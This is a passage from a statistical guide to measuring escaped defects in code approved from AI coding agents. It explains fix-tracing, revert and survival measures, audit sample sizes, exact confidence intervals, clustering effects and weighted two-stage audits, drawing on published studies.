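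An auditor can estimate the 75% from the hand check, but cannot learn the 40%, the share of defects that surface, from the project's history. Guessing 60% for that share would turn the 21 into an estimate of 47, while guessing 20% would give 140. Correcting the count therefore requires an outside estimate of the share, for instance from hidden tests on a random sample of the same changes.

Some defects stay hidden because nobody uses the code, or nobody uses it in a way that triggers the failure. The pagination function from the section on hidden tests drops the last page only when the number of items is an exact multiple of the page size. With 50 orders to a page, a customer with 50 orders would see none and would probably complain. A customer with 200 would see the first 150 and might not notice. If the company has not yet released the feature, nobody will notice the defect. An auditor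 can check usage logs to see whether the changed code ran during the window, and report the defect rate separately for code that ran.

Other changes are too recent for the auditor to have followed them through the whole window. Counting them as free of defects makes the rate too low. Suppose an auditor follows 1,000 changes for up to 30 days, and 20 of them need a fix in the first 15 days. Another 490 merged so recently that the auditor cannot follow them past day 15. Of the remaining 490, five need a fix between days 16 and 30. Dividing 25 by 1,000 gives 2.5%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when they cannot follow all patients for equally long, multiplies the shares that got through each period without a fix:

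(980 ÷ 1,000) × (485 ÷ 490) = 0.97

The estimated share that needs a fix within 30 days is therefore 3.0%. The method assumes that recent changes are as likely to need a fix as older ones, which may not hold if the team has just switched to a new version of the agent. The simpler alternative is to drop every change that has not yet been followed for 30 days, but this leaves a smaller and older sample.

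### Follow-up fixes after agent merges

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests from five agents in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. They began with 6,774 and dropped about a third because the data ended less than 30 days after the merge, which left 4,505. They counted a later pull request as a candidate fix if the same project merged it within 30 days, the AIDev dataset labelled it as a fix, and it edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change all the time, such as changelogs.

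By this rule, 1,032 of the agent pull requests (22.9%) had a candidate fix. Two of the researchers then examined 50 pairs of a merged change and its candidate, and agreed on 45. A language model classified the other pairs. A fix counted as verified only if it corrected the specific change the first pull request had made. Only 203 pull requests (4.5%) had a verified fix, so the candidate rule alone would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

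One of the researchers rechecked a sample of the model's verdicts and confirmed 27 of the 30 positive ones, which lowers the estimate to 4.1%. This adjustment removes false links but does not add missing ones. The search could not find fixes that touched only other files, came after 30 days or belonged to a pull request with another label. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat the verified rate as a minimum. Half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week, but some defects may take months to surface.

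The judges' "verified" label is based on reading titles, descriptions, commit messages and code. Nobody ran the original change to confirm that it failed. The 4.5% covers all merges, including those nobody reviewed, so it is not an escaped-defect rate for approved code.

The comparison with human developers used merges up to the end of May 2025, so that both groups had 30 days of follow-up before a shared cut-off on 28 June. Of 2,012 agent merges, 74 (3.68%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix (merges with a fix divided by merges without one) were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes were rare, the ratio of the rates was almost the same, at 1.59.

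The figure of 1.62 is a Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which compares agents and humans inside each repository before combining the results. Let *a* and *b* be a repository's agent merges with and without a fix, *c* and *d* its human merges with and without one, and *n* the total. The pooled ratio is:

odds ratio = sum of (*a* × *d* ÷ *n*) ÷ sum of (*b* × *c* ÷ *n*)

Pooling merges across projects can make agents look worse than humans even when the two have the same fix rate within each project. For example, if 10% of merges need a fix in one project and 2% in another, whoever wrote them, and agents wrote 800 of the first project's 1,000 merges and 200 of the second's 1,000, then the pooled fix rates are 8.4% for agents and 3.6% for humans. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio, which compares agents with humans within each project before combining the results, is exactly 1.

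The method controls for differences between projects but not between tasks. If a project gives its agents harder or easier work than its people, the odds ratio will reflect that too. The interval is also wide, so agent merges might need fixes only slightly more often than human merges or more than twice as often. The result comes mainly from Codex and Devin as they were in the first half of 2025, because the shared cut-off left only four merges from Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot.

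The agent that wrote the faulty change opened 69.6% of the fixes to merged agent code, and humans opened 27.4%. Humans opened 89.1% of the fixes to merged human code. An auditor who counts only human corrections would therefore miss most repairs to agent code. An agent may also correct its earlier mistake in a pull request for a new feature without mentioning it. To find such repairs, the auditor can examine every later change to the agent's lines, whatever its label, and check whether the old version fails a test that the new one passes.

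An agent that changes its own merged code may be continuing the original work rather than fixing a defect. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Of the 20 they examined, 14 continued the same task or were the next step in a series of similar tasks. Counting every quick follow-up as evidence of a defect would therefore include some planned work.

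Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for warning signs present at the time of the merge, and the clearest was the number of commits. Within a repository, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another of similar size had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. An auditor with little time could examine changes with many commits first, though that sample would not represent all approved changes.

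### Tracing a fix back to the change that caused it

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found no sign that agent changes cause more bugs than human ones. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by humans, all from Python projects on GitHub. They balanced the numbers within each repository and period but did not pair individual changes.

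The study linked bugs to earlier changes using SZZ, a method named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. SZZ first finds commits that fix bugs, which this study did by searching commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "fix". It then finds the earlier commit that last touched each line the fix changed or deleted, and treats that commit as the suspected cause.

SZZ works well for the pagination bug because the fix changes `<` to `<=` in one line of the loop, and the agent's commit was the last to touch that line. But if a colleague had reformatted the line since then, basic SZZ would blame the colleague. If a developer fixed the function's endless loop on a page size of zero by adding a check at the top, SZZ would have nothing to trace because the fix changes no existing line. A fix that also tidied unrelated code would implicate whoever wrote that code.

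These errors are common. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of the SZZ tool they used. In that evaluation, only 39% of the commits the tool flagged had introduced a bug (its precision), and it flagged 67% of all bug-introducing commits (its recall).

Errors of this size can hide a real difference. Suppose 4% of agent changes and 2.5% of human changes introduce a bug, a ratio of 1.6. With a recall of 0.67, SZZ would correctly flag 2.7% of all agent changes and 1.7% of all human changes. With a precision of 0.39 and false positives spread equally across both groups, it would also wrongly flag about 3.4% of the changes in each. The totals would be 6.1% and 5.1%, a ratio of only 1.2. With 2,275 changes per group, a difference that small would usually not be statistically significant.

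Changes wrongly identified as having introduced a bug do not easily explain the direction of the result, though. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts, and in every part agent changes were slightly less likely than human changes to have introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was very small.

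Differences between the samples may explain the rest of the disagreement with Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. The SZZ study covered only Python, accepted projects with as few as about 100 stars, and included pull requests up to November 2025, when the agents were newer. It also counted bug fixes differently. A fix could be a single commit at any time before the data ended, but it had to alter lines written in the earlier change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required a separate pull request within 30 days but accepted any edit to the same file if the judges found that it corrected the change.

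The SZZ study did not follow every change for the same length of time, so there was more time to find bugs in older changes than in newer ones. The share of agent changes found to have introduced a bug fell between the second and third parts of the study period. The researchers suggest that teams had gained experience and the agents had improved, but part of the fall could be due to the shorter follow-up for newer changes.

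The higher odds that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found are better supported, because people and a tested model judge checked what each fix corrected. But the finding covers two agents over a few months, so an auditor can't assume it holds for a newer agent at another company.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) uses a method similar to SZZ but cruder. When a human fixes a bug in a file, the method identifies the previous commit to that file. Claude Code had written that commit only a third as often as its overall share of commits would predict. This is weak evidence that its code has fewer bugs, because the commit just before a fix may not have touched the faulty lines, and the measure leaves out bugs that an agent fixed, which may be most of the bugs in agent code.

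### What a revert count measures

Reverts are easier to identify than fixes, but published revert figures do not all measure the same thing. In *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) report that 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests "contain at least one reverting commit". Readers could easily mistake this for the share of the agents' merged work that projects later reverted.

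A pull request can contain a reverting commit even if nobody undid the pull request itself. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a case in which Devin edited a file it should have left alone, and the maintainer told it to undo the edit before the merge. If the agent does this with a reverting commit, the pull request contains one even though the mistake never entered the main code. An agent may also open a pull request just to revert someone else's change. But when a project undoes an agent's merged work, the reverting commit is usually in a later pull request, which a human may have opened.

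The differences between agents are another reason not to use the 2.66% as an estimate of how often merged agent changes are defective. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. In the merged pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, the median pull request had one commit for Codex and four for Copilot. A pull request with a single commit has no earlier commit of its own to undo, so part of the gap may come from how often the two tools commit their work.

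To measure how often approved code is reverted, an auditor should start from each merged change and search forward for a commit that undoes it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that 1.1% of Claude Code's commits were reverted, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. The lower rate does not show that Claude Code makes fewer mistakes, because teams often correct a faulty change with another edit instead of undoing it, and they may do so more often when an agent can write the correction in minutes.

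Teams also revert code that works. Oukay and colleagues sorted 500 reverting commits by cause. Code that did not work correctly accounted for 22.1%, unintended side effects or overly complex solutions for 22.3%, poor code quality for 17.7%, and problems with dependencies (outside packages that a program relies on) for 12.5%. Only some of these causes count as defects in the sense used here. Teams may also revert a correct change to postpone a release or because they have dropped the feature. The auditor should record the reason for each revert and count only those that followed a confirmed defect.

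### When review shrinks and the measures stay flat

If a company cuts back on review and sees no rise in reverts or fixes, it can't conclude from this that its code is as correct as before. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm where that conclusion would be easy to draw. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

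The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with substantive human review, meaning at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half. Some reviewers may read the code carefully and approve it without commenting, so the 21% doesn't measure how many pull requests someone examined closely.

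Over the same period, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether the author of an AI-written change opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but these authors were busier in general and also opened more pull requests for new features, by 4.8 points. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated the extra fixing at 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after 14. Neither was statistically significant.

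Neither measure can detect a modest rise in defects. The revert measure counts the pull requests that undo earlier ones, not the ones that were undone, so it does not show whether the failed code was written by AI or by humans. It can also fall when output is growing, because reverts come later than the merges they undo. Suppose a team always reverts 1% of its merges a month later, and merges rise from 1,000 one month to 1,200 the next. The ten reverts in the second month are then 0.83% of that month's merges, although the code is no better.

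The follow-up measure is very noisy. After 45.5% of pull requests, the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The published p-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, about three times the escaped-defect rate in the invented example. That defect rate could therefore double or triple without a detectable change in the measure. The measure also excludes fixes by other authors.

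A more precise count could also stay flat if people became worse at noticing defects. In the invented example, suppose reviewers grew more lenient and escaped defects doubled from 69 to 138. Suppose also that only 20% of defects surfaced within the window, instead of 40%, because fewer people read the code. With 75% of those linked, the count would be 138 × 0.20 × 0.75, which is again about 21.

As AI use grew, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, which suggests more defects. Without the company's bug tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new AI-written ones. AI tools also give their pull requests more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to recognize. In this company, the researchers could classify 78% of AI-labelled pull requests by title, but only 63% of the others.

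The same effect could have inflated the odds ratio of 1.62 in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Agents wrote most of the fixes to agent merges, and humans wrote most of the fixes to human merges. If the dataset's labels identified agent-written fixes more reliably than human-written ones, the search would have missed more of the fixes to human code. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

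He and colleagues take their flat measures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but write that "we cannot rule out quality costs". They point out that the company may have applied the AI label to safer changes, and that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems do not show up as reverts or quick fixes. A company in this position could run hidden tests on a random sample of approved changes every few months, because the tests' chance of finding a defect does not depend on how closely staff read the code.

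### How long code survives, and why people change it

Some researchers measure how long individual lines of code last before someone changes or deletes them. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) used this approach to test the common belief that projects merge agent code quickly and throw it away soon after. The later paper by Rahman and colleagues reports the results for 2,802 merged pull requests that added 854,139 lines across 215 repositories.

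These studies report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely two groups of lines are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer than human ones. When each pull request counted equally and lines were compared only within the same repository, the ratio was 0.83. The difference came from agents that developers supervise closely, mainly Copilot and Codex, with a ratio of 0.76. For Devin, which works more independently, the ratio was 0.95, which was not statistically different from 1.

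These results are evidence against the idea that agent code is disposable, but they do not show that the code is correct. A defective line can survive for years if nobody runs it, and developers often replace correct lines when they extend a feature. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four commits that modify earlier code fixes a defect, for both agent and human code.

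Survival results also depend on seemingly technical choices. Rahman and colleagues analysed the same data in 88 ways. When they compared code across repositories and treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses that people changed Devin's lines sooner than human ones. That assumption is unrealistic, since one commit often changes hundreds of lines at once. When they allowed for similarities within each repository, they found this in only three of the 22, and in one they found that Devin's lines lasted longer. They found no significant difference within repositories, but only 31 repositories had both kinds of code, so they could have detected only a difference of roughly threefold or more.

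Restricting the analysis to changes with at least eight months of follow-up excluded 61.7% of Devin's lines and raised its hazard ratio across repositories from 0.90 to 1.70. The ratio reversed direction because the restriction removed the more recent pull requests and left a different set of changes, not because the follow-up was longer. An auditor who tries several windows should therefore report all of them.

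Code survival tracks defects more closely when modifications are sorted by purpose. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed agent and human code in 182 repositories for up to 13 months. Overall modification rates were similar, but agent code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, security fixes and reverts.

Rahman and colleagues tried a similar analysis on their own data. Agent code appeared to need fewer corrections when they sorted commits mainly by keywords (hazard ratio 0.68) but more when language models did the sorting (1.37), and neither result was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed very well with the labels one of them gave 100 commits by hand, so their finding may be sound. But an auditor who reports a difference in corrective changes should repeat the analysis with a second way of classifying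 them.

Xia and Miller also found that the maintenance burden of agent code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review. Review may prevent some of this work, but projects that skip review may also have weaker tests or less experienced developers.

Averages over all agents can hide large differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes from five agents and from humans for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than from the humans. A company that uses two agents should therefore calculate a separate rate for each.

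Some problems remain in the code long after the merge. In *Debt behind the AI boom* (2026), Liu and colleagues used static analysis, in which a tool scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that 22.7% of the issues that agents had introduced were still present in the latest version of the projects. The tool's warnings are not confirmed defects, and many concern style. The other 77.3% were not necessarily repaired, since deleting or rewriting the code also removes the warning. An auditor can have an engineer take a sample of the remaining warnings and try to write a failing test for each. Each test that fails shows a defect that no revert, fix or user complaint had revealed.

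## How many approved changes to audit when serious errors are rare

Auditing a random sample of approved changes avoids the undercounting that comes from relying on reverts and follow-up fixes, but the sample has to be large because serious defects are rare. The calculations below assume that auditors make no mistakes. Even experts miss rare defects, so the next section corrects for audit errors.

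At the invented example's escaped-defect rate of 0.69%, a random audit of 400 approved changes would find 2.76 defects on average. It would have about a 6% chance (0.9931^400) of finding none. About one audit in seven would find five or more, giving an estimated rate of at least 1.25%. Two auditors could therefore report rates of 0% and 1.25% for the same code without either making a mistake.

### What a clean audit rules out

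Suppose an audit of *n* independent changes finds no defects. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If an audit of 300 changes finds no defects, it rules out only defect rates above about 1%, so 10,000 approved changes could still contain 100 defects. In the invented example, one in eight audits of 300 changes would find no defects.

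Lower limits require auditing far more items. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact version of the rule, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), to plan an audit of false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. To get the limit below 0.1%, the audit must cover 2,995 items and find no false alarms.

The 95% means that if many auditors used this method, at least 95% of their limits would be at or above the true error rate. It does not mean that a particular agent's error rate has a 95% chance of being below its limit. That probability also depends on what the auditor knew about the agent beforehand.

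Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that a trial did not observe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. An auditor who reports "no serious defects found" should likewise state how many changes they checked and how.

### Exact intervals and the normal approximation

The rule of three applies only when an audit finds no defects, and most audits of a few hundred changes will find some. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval extends the same reasoning to any count. Its upper end is the defect rate at which an audit would have only a 2.5% chance of finding the observed number of defects or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which the chance of finding that number or more would be only 2.5%.

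The usual textbook interval relies on the normal approximation, which treats the estimated rate as if it followed a bell curve. It takes the observed rate *r* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*). For an audit of 400 changes, the two methods give these 95% intervals:

| Defects found | Normal approximation | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.92% |
| 1 | −0.24% to 0.74% | 0.01% to 1.38% |
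| 3 | −0.10% to 1.60% | 0.15% to 2.18% |

When an audit finds no defects, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known to be exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out the same problem in small tests of language models. With one or three defects, the interval includes impossible negative rates. Its upper end is also too low, because the uncertainty extends further above the observed rate than below it, since a low count is fairly likely even when the true rate is much higher.

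These errors can make a "95%" interval wrong most of the time. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) reports that with about 600 observations and a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the normal interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time. The other 55% of samples contain no events, so the interval is just zero.

The exact interval at zero defects is 0.92%, not the 0.75% that the rule of three gives for 400 changes, because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. Either is valid if the auditor chooses it before seeing the result. The Python library SciPy calculates both:

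```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

binomtest(3, 400).proportion_ci(method="exact")    # 0.15% to 2.18%
binomtest(0, 400, alternative="less").proportion_ci(method="exact")  # up to 0.75%
```

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well with small counts. The choice barely affects the upper limit here, since the Wilson interval for three defects in 400 also ends at 2.18%. For a claim about safety, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is slightly too narrow.

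No interval formula makes up for a small sample, though. McGrath and Burke argue that the margin of error should be judged relative to the rate, and they recommend a margin between 10% and 50% of the rate. Once the sample is large enough for that, the common intervals perform similarly. Estimating a rate of 0.69% to within half its value takes about 2,200 audited changes by their formula for the normal interval, and more with the exact interval.

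### The cost of comparing two agent versions

A team often wants to know whether a new version of its agent is worse than the old one. Suppose the escaped-defect rate doubles from 0.69% to 1.38%. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of audited changes per version is approximately:

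*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the rates above, *n* is about 3,400 for each version, so the team has to audit about 6,800 changes in all. It would expect to find about 23 defects from the old version and 47 from the new one.

| New version's rate (old version: 0.69%) | Audited changes per version |
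|---|---|
| 1.04% (half as high again) | about 11,300 |
| 1.38% (double) | about 3,400 |
| 2.07% (triple) | about 1,100 |

With 400 changes per version, the team would detect a doubling of the serious error rate less than one time in five, so the most likely result would be "no significant difference" whether or not the rate had doubled. The report should therefore give the interval around the difference to show how large an increase the team could have missed.

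A team can reduce this number in two ways. If it already knew the old version's rate precisely from earlier audits, it would need only about 1,400 changes from the new version. It could also give both versions the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing for tests of language models because it removes variation in question difficulty from the comparison. If the two versions' defects had a correlation of 0.3 across tasks, about 2,400 tasks would be enough. But the audit could use a pair only if reviewers approved both changes, and the team would have to pay for the duplicate work and reviews.

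### Defect types that the audit never sees

Some kinds of defect are much rarer than defects as a whole. If 5 in every 10,000 approved changes contain a certain type, such as code that deletes customer data, an audit of 400 changes has an 18% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 6,000 changes, since 0.9995^6,000 is about 0.05. The rule of three gives the same figure, 3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000. If the auditor were sampling from a closed batch of 10,000 that contained exactly five, about 4,500 would be enough, because each clean change drawn raises the chance that the next one is defective. The larger figure is the right one for judging the agent's future changes.

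An auditor can also estimate the chance that the next change contains a type of defect the audit has not yet found. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of items examined. If an audit of 3,400 changes finds 23 defects, and nine of them are the only example of their type, that chance is about 9 ÷ 3,400, or 0.26%. This is more than a third of the overall defect rate, so a list of known types would be a poor guide to future failures.

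*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had described the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 types. Drawing sessions at random, they needed an average of 3,045 before their method could certify that the chance of a new type in the next session was below 10%. This result covers failures of any kind in whole sessions, not just serious defects in approved code, and it would have changed with a finer or coarser grouping. It still suggests that agents' failures can vary widely.

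### Changes that share a reviewer or repository

All the sample sizes so far assume that defects occur independently across changes. In practice, a hurried reviewer may approve several defective changes, and a repository with poor tests may accumulate them. Twenty changes approved by one reviewer therefore provide less information than twenty approved by different people.

The design effect measures the loss. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

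design effect = 1 + ρ × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of audited changes in each group and ρ is the correlation between two changes in the same group. With 20 changes per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95. An audit of 400 changes is then as informative as an audit of about 205 independent changes (400 ÷ 1.95). If it finds no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate is roughly 1.5% instead of 0.75%. Comparing two agent versions would require about 6,600 changes per version instead of 3,400.

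A correlation of 0.05 is substantial for rare events. Once an auditor has found one defective change, another change approved by the same reviewer has a 5.7% chance of being defective (0.0069 + 0.05 × 0.9931), eight times the average. The true correlation could be lower or higher. According to the same guide on educational research, most correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.20.

There is little evidence on how strongly defects in agent code cluster. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found a correlation of 0.39 between the times that agent pull requests in the same repository took to be merged or closed. This number is unsuitable for defects, because it would imply that after one defective change, 39% of the repository's other approved changes were defective too. But Russo also found that rejection of agent pull requests varied more between repositories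 than rejection of human ones. Such large differences in reviewing make some clustering of defects likely.

Unequal group sizes reduce the effective sample further. In the data for *VeeReview*, one repository supplied 24.8% of the agent pull requests. Suppose 100 of an auditor's 400 changes come from one repository and 20 come from each of 15 others. Using the average group size of 25 as *m* gives an effective sample of 182, which is too high because a quarter of the changes are in a group of 100. Replacing *m* with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total (16,000 ÷ 400 = 40) gives a more realistic 136.

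Taking fewer changes from each group loses less information. Auditing five changes from each of 80 reviewers gives a design effect of only 1.2, so the 400 changes provide about as much information as 333 independent ones. A company with 20 reviewers can't audit 400 changes this way, and each additional change from the same reviewers adds less information.

Clustered standard errors estimate the loss from the data instead of assuming a correlation. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found them three times as large as ordinary standard errors, equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors, but they don't help much in a small defect audit. If the audit finds no defects, the clustered error is zero as well, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals were also unreliable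 with little data. An auditor who finds few or no defects should report the result under several assumed correlations. With 20 changes per reviewer, the upper limit on the defect rate after a clean audit of 400 changes would be about 0.9% for a correlation of 0.01 and 2.2% for 0.10.

### Looking at the results before the audit ends

Audits take months, and few teams will wait until the end to look at the results. Looking early is harmless if it doesn't affect any decisions, but stopping the audit as soon as the team likes the results makes them less reliable.

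An auditor who checks 299 changes and finds no defects can report with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 1%. The 95% upper limit is also below 1% for one defect in 473 changes, two in 628 or three in 773, so an auditor who finds a defect might extend the audit to the next size. But each limit assumes that the audit's size was fixed in advance. If the true rate is exactly 1%, an auditor who is willing to stop at any of the four sizes will wrongly report a rate below 1% about 11% of the time, not 5%.

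The same thing happens in comparisons. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that testing accumulating results at the 5% level each time gives a 14% chance of a false alarm with five looks and 19% with ten. Testing at the 1.58% level for five planned looks, or 1.06% for ten, keeps the overall risk at 5%. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* describes later alternatives. O'Brien and Fleming's method is very strict at first and close to the ordinary level at the end, so a team that doesn't stop early loses little. Lan and DeMets's method divides the 5% among the looks as they occur, so the team doesn't have to fix their number or timing beforehand.

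Newer methods allow a team to check the results after each audited change and stop whenever it wants. They work like a betting game. To test whether the defect rate is below 1%, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Each clean change increases the money by 0.5%, and each defective one reduces it by 49.5%. If the true rate is 1%, the gains and losses balance on average, and if it is higher, the auditor tends to lose money. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however many changes the auditor checks. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore stop and report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

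With these stakes, this freedom means the auditor needs 601 clean changes instead of 299, or 739 if one is defective. Higher stakes would shorten a clean audit, but the auditor would then lose most of the money on a single defect. Li and colleagues avoid choosing one stake by averaging over many. They also average over different starting points, because the chance of finding a new type of failure is high at first and falls as testing continues.

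### When a few defects cause most of the harm

The 69 approved defects in the invented example are all serious, but they need not be equally harmful. Suppose that 64 of them cost $1,000 each to fix, and the other five destroy customer data at a cost of $200,000 each. The total is $1,064,000, and those five account for 94% of it. Now suppose a new version of the agent causes 32 of the cheaper defects and ten of the expensive ones. The escaped-defect rate falls from 0.69% to 0.42%, but the total cost almost doubles to $2,032,000.

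Estimating the average cost from a sample doesn't solve this. Most audits of 400 changes would contain none of the five expensive defects, so the estimated cost would be far too low. If an audit happened to contain one, the estimate would be 25 such defects among the 10,000 changes, at a cost of $5 million.

Reporting each severity level separately at least shows what the audit can't establish. The auditor should define the levels before looking at any changes, by the harm a defect could do, since a bug that exposes passwords is severe even if nobody has exploited it yet. The rule of three then applies to any level at which the audit finds no defects. If an audit of 400 changes finds three defects, none of which destroys data, the upper limit for data-destroying defects is still 0.75%, the same as the observed rate for all defects together. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating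 safety signals* warns that in drug safety, the rule can similarly make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. The auditor should print the limit next to the number of changes examined so that nobody reads it as an estimate of the rate.

Comparing versions by severity level also requires more audits. Detecting a doubling of the worst defects from 5 to 10 in every 10,000 changes takes about 47,000 audited changes per version. If a team tests four levels separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 19%. Testing each at 1.25% keeps the overall risk at 5% but requires still larger samples. A team can reduce the number of audits it needs by sampling more of the changes that could do the most damage, as long as it corrects the estimates for the uneven sampling.

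The upper limit on the defect rate per change also has to be multiplied by the number of changes. If an audit of 3,000 changes finds no data-destroying defects, the upper limit is 0.1%, which still allows ten in the next 10,000 merges. How risk grows with repeated attempts can depend on the task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that failed all ten tries at each of four steps in a dangerous task. If every failure sent the agent back to the start, this record could support a claim that it had at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent kept its progress after each failure, the record could support that claim for only ten attempts.

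A larger sample may not be a realistic way to guard against the worst defects. Li and colleagues note that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect could cause unlimited damage. A team can still limit the damage, for example by keeping backups that the agent cannot delete or releasing risky changes to a small share of users first.

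## Correcting estimates for targeted sampling and imperfect checks

An auditor can find more defects with the same number of expert reviews by checking suspicious changes at a higher rate. In a two-stage audit, a quick automated screen first scores every approved change. The screen might be a language model, a static-analysis tool or a simple rule such as counting commits. Experts then check random samples from the suspicious and unsuspicious groups, taking a larger share of the suspicious one. This uneven sampling makes the raw results misleading, so the auditor has to correct for it. If the experts or tests make mistakes, the auditor needs a second correction.

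### Weighting a targeted sample

Suppose a screen in the invented example flags 500 of the 10,000 approved changes, and 50 of those are defective. The other 9,500 include the remaining 19 defective changes. Experts who make no mistakes audit 200 changes from each group. On average, they find 20 defective changes in the flagged sample and 0.4 in the unflagged one. The raw share of defective changes across both samples is 20.4 out of 400, or 5.1%, which is more than seven times the true escaped-defect rate of 0.69%.

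The raw share is too high because flagged changes make up half of the audit but only 5% of the approved changes. To repair it, the auditor weights each audited change by the inverse of its selection probability. A flagged change had a 200 in 500 chance of selection, so its weight is 2.5. An unflagged change had a 200 in 9,500 chance, so its weight is 47.5. The estimated number of defects is:

20 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 50 + 19 = 69

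These figures are averages over many audits, so a count can be fractional, such as 0.4 defects. A single audit with 20 flagged defects and no unflagged ones would give a rate of 0.50%, and one unflagged defect would raise it to 0.98%.

The weights are valid only if the auditor selects changes for expert review at random and records each change's probability of selection. Engineers can still investigate changes that look odd, but those finds belong in a separate list. Setting a minimum probability is also wise, because a single defective change with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection would, if selected, count as 1,000 defects and add 10 percentage points to the estimated rate.

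### How much a screen can save

Weighting removes the bias, but the precision of the estimate depends on how the auditor divides the work. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate. For a two-stage audit, it is:

standard error = √(sum over groups of *W*² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Here *W* is the group's share of all approved changes, *r* is its defect rate and *n* is the number audited. The formula leaves out the finite-population correction, which would make the errors slightly smaller.

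| How the auditor chooses 400 changes | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole batch | about 20 | about 380 | 0.41 |
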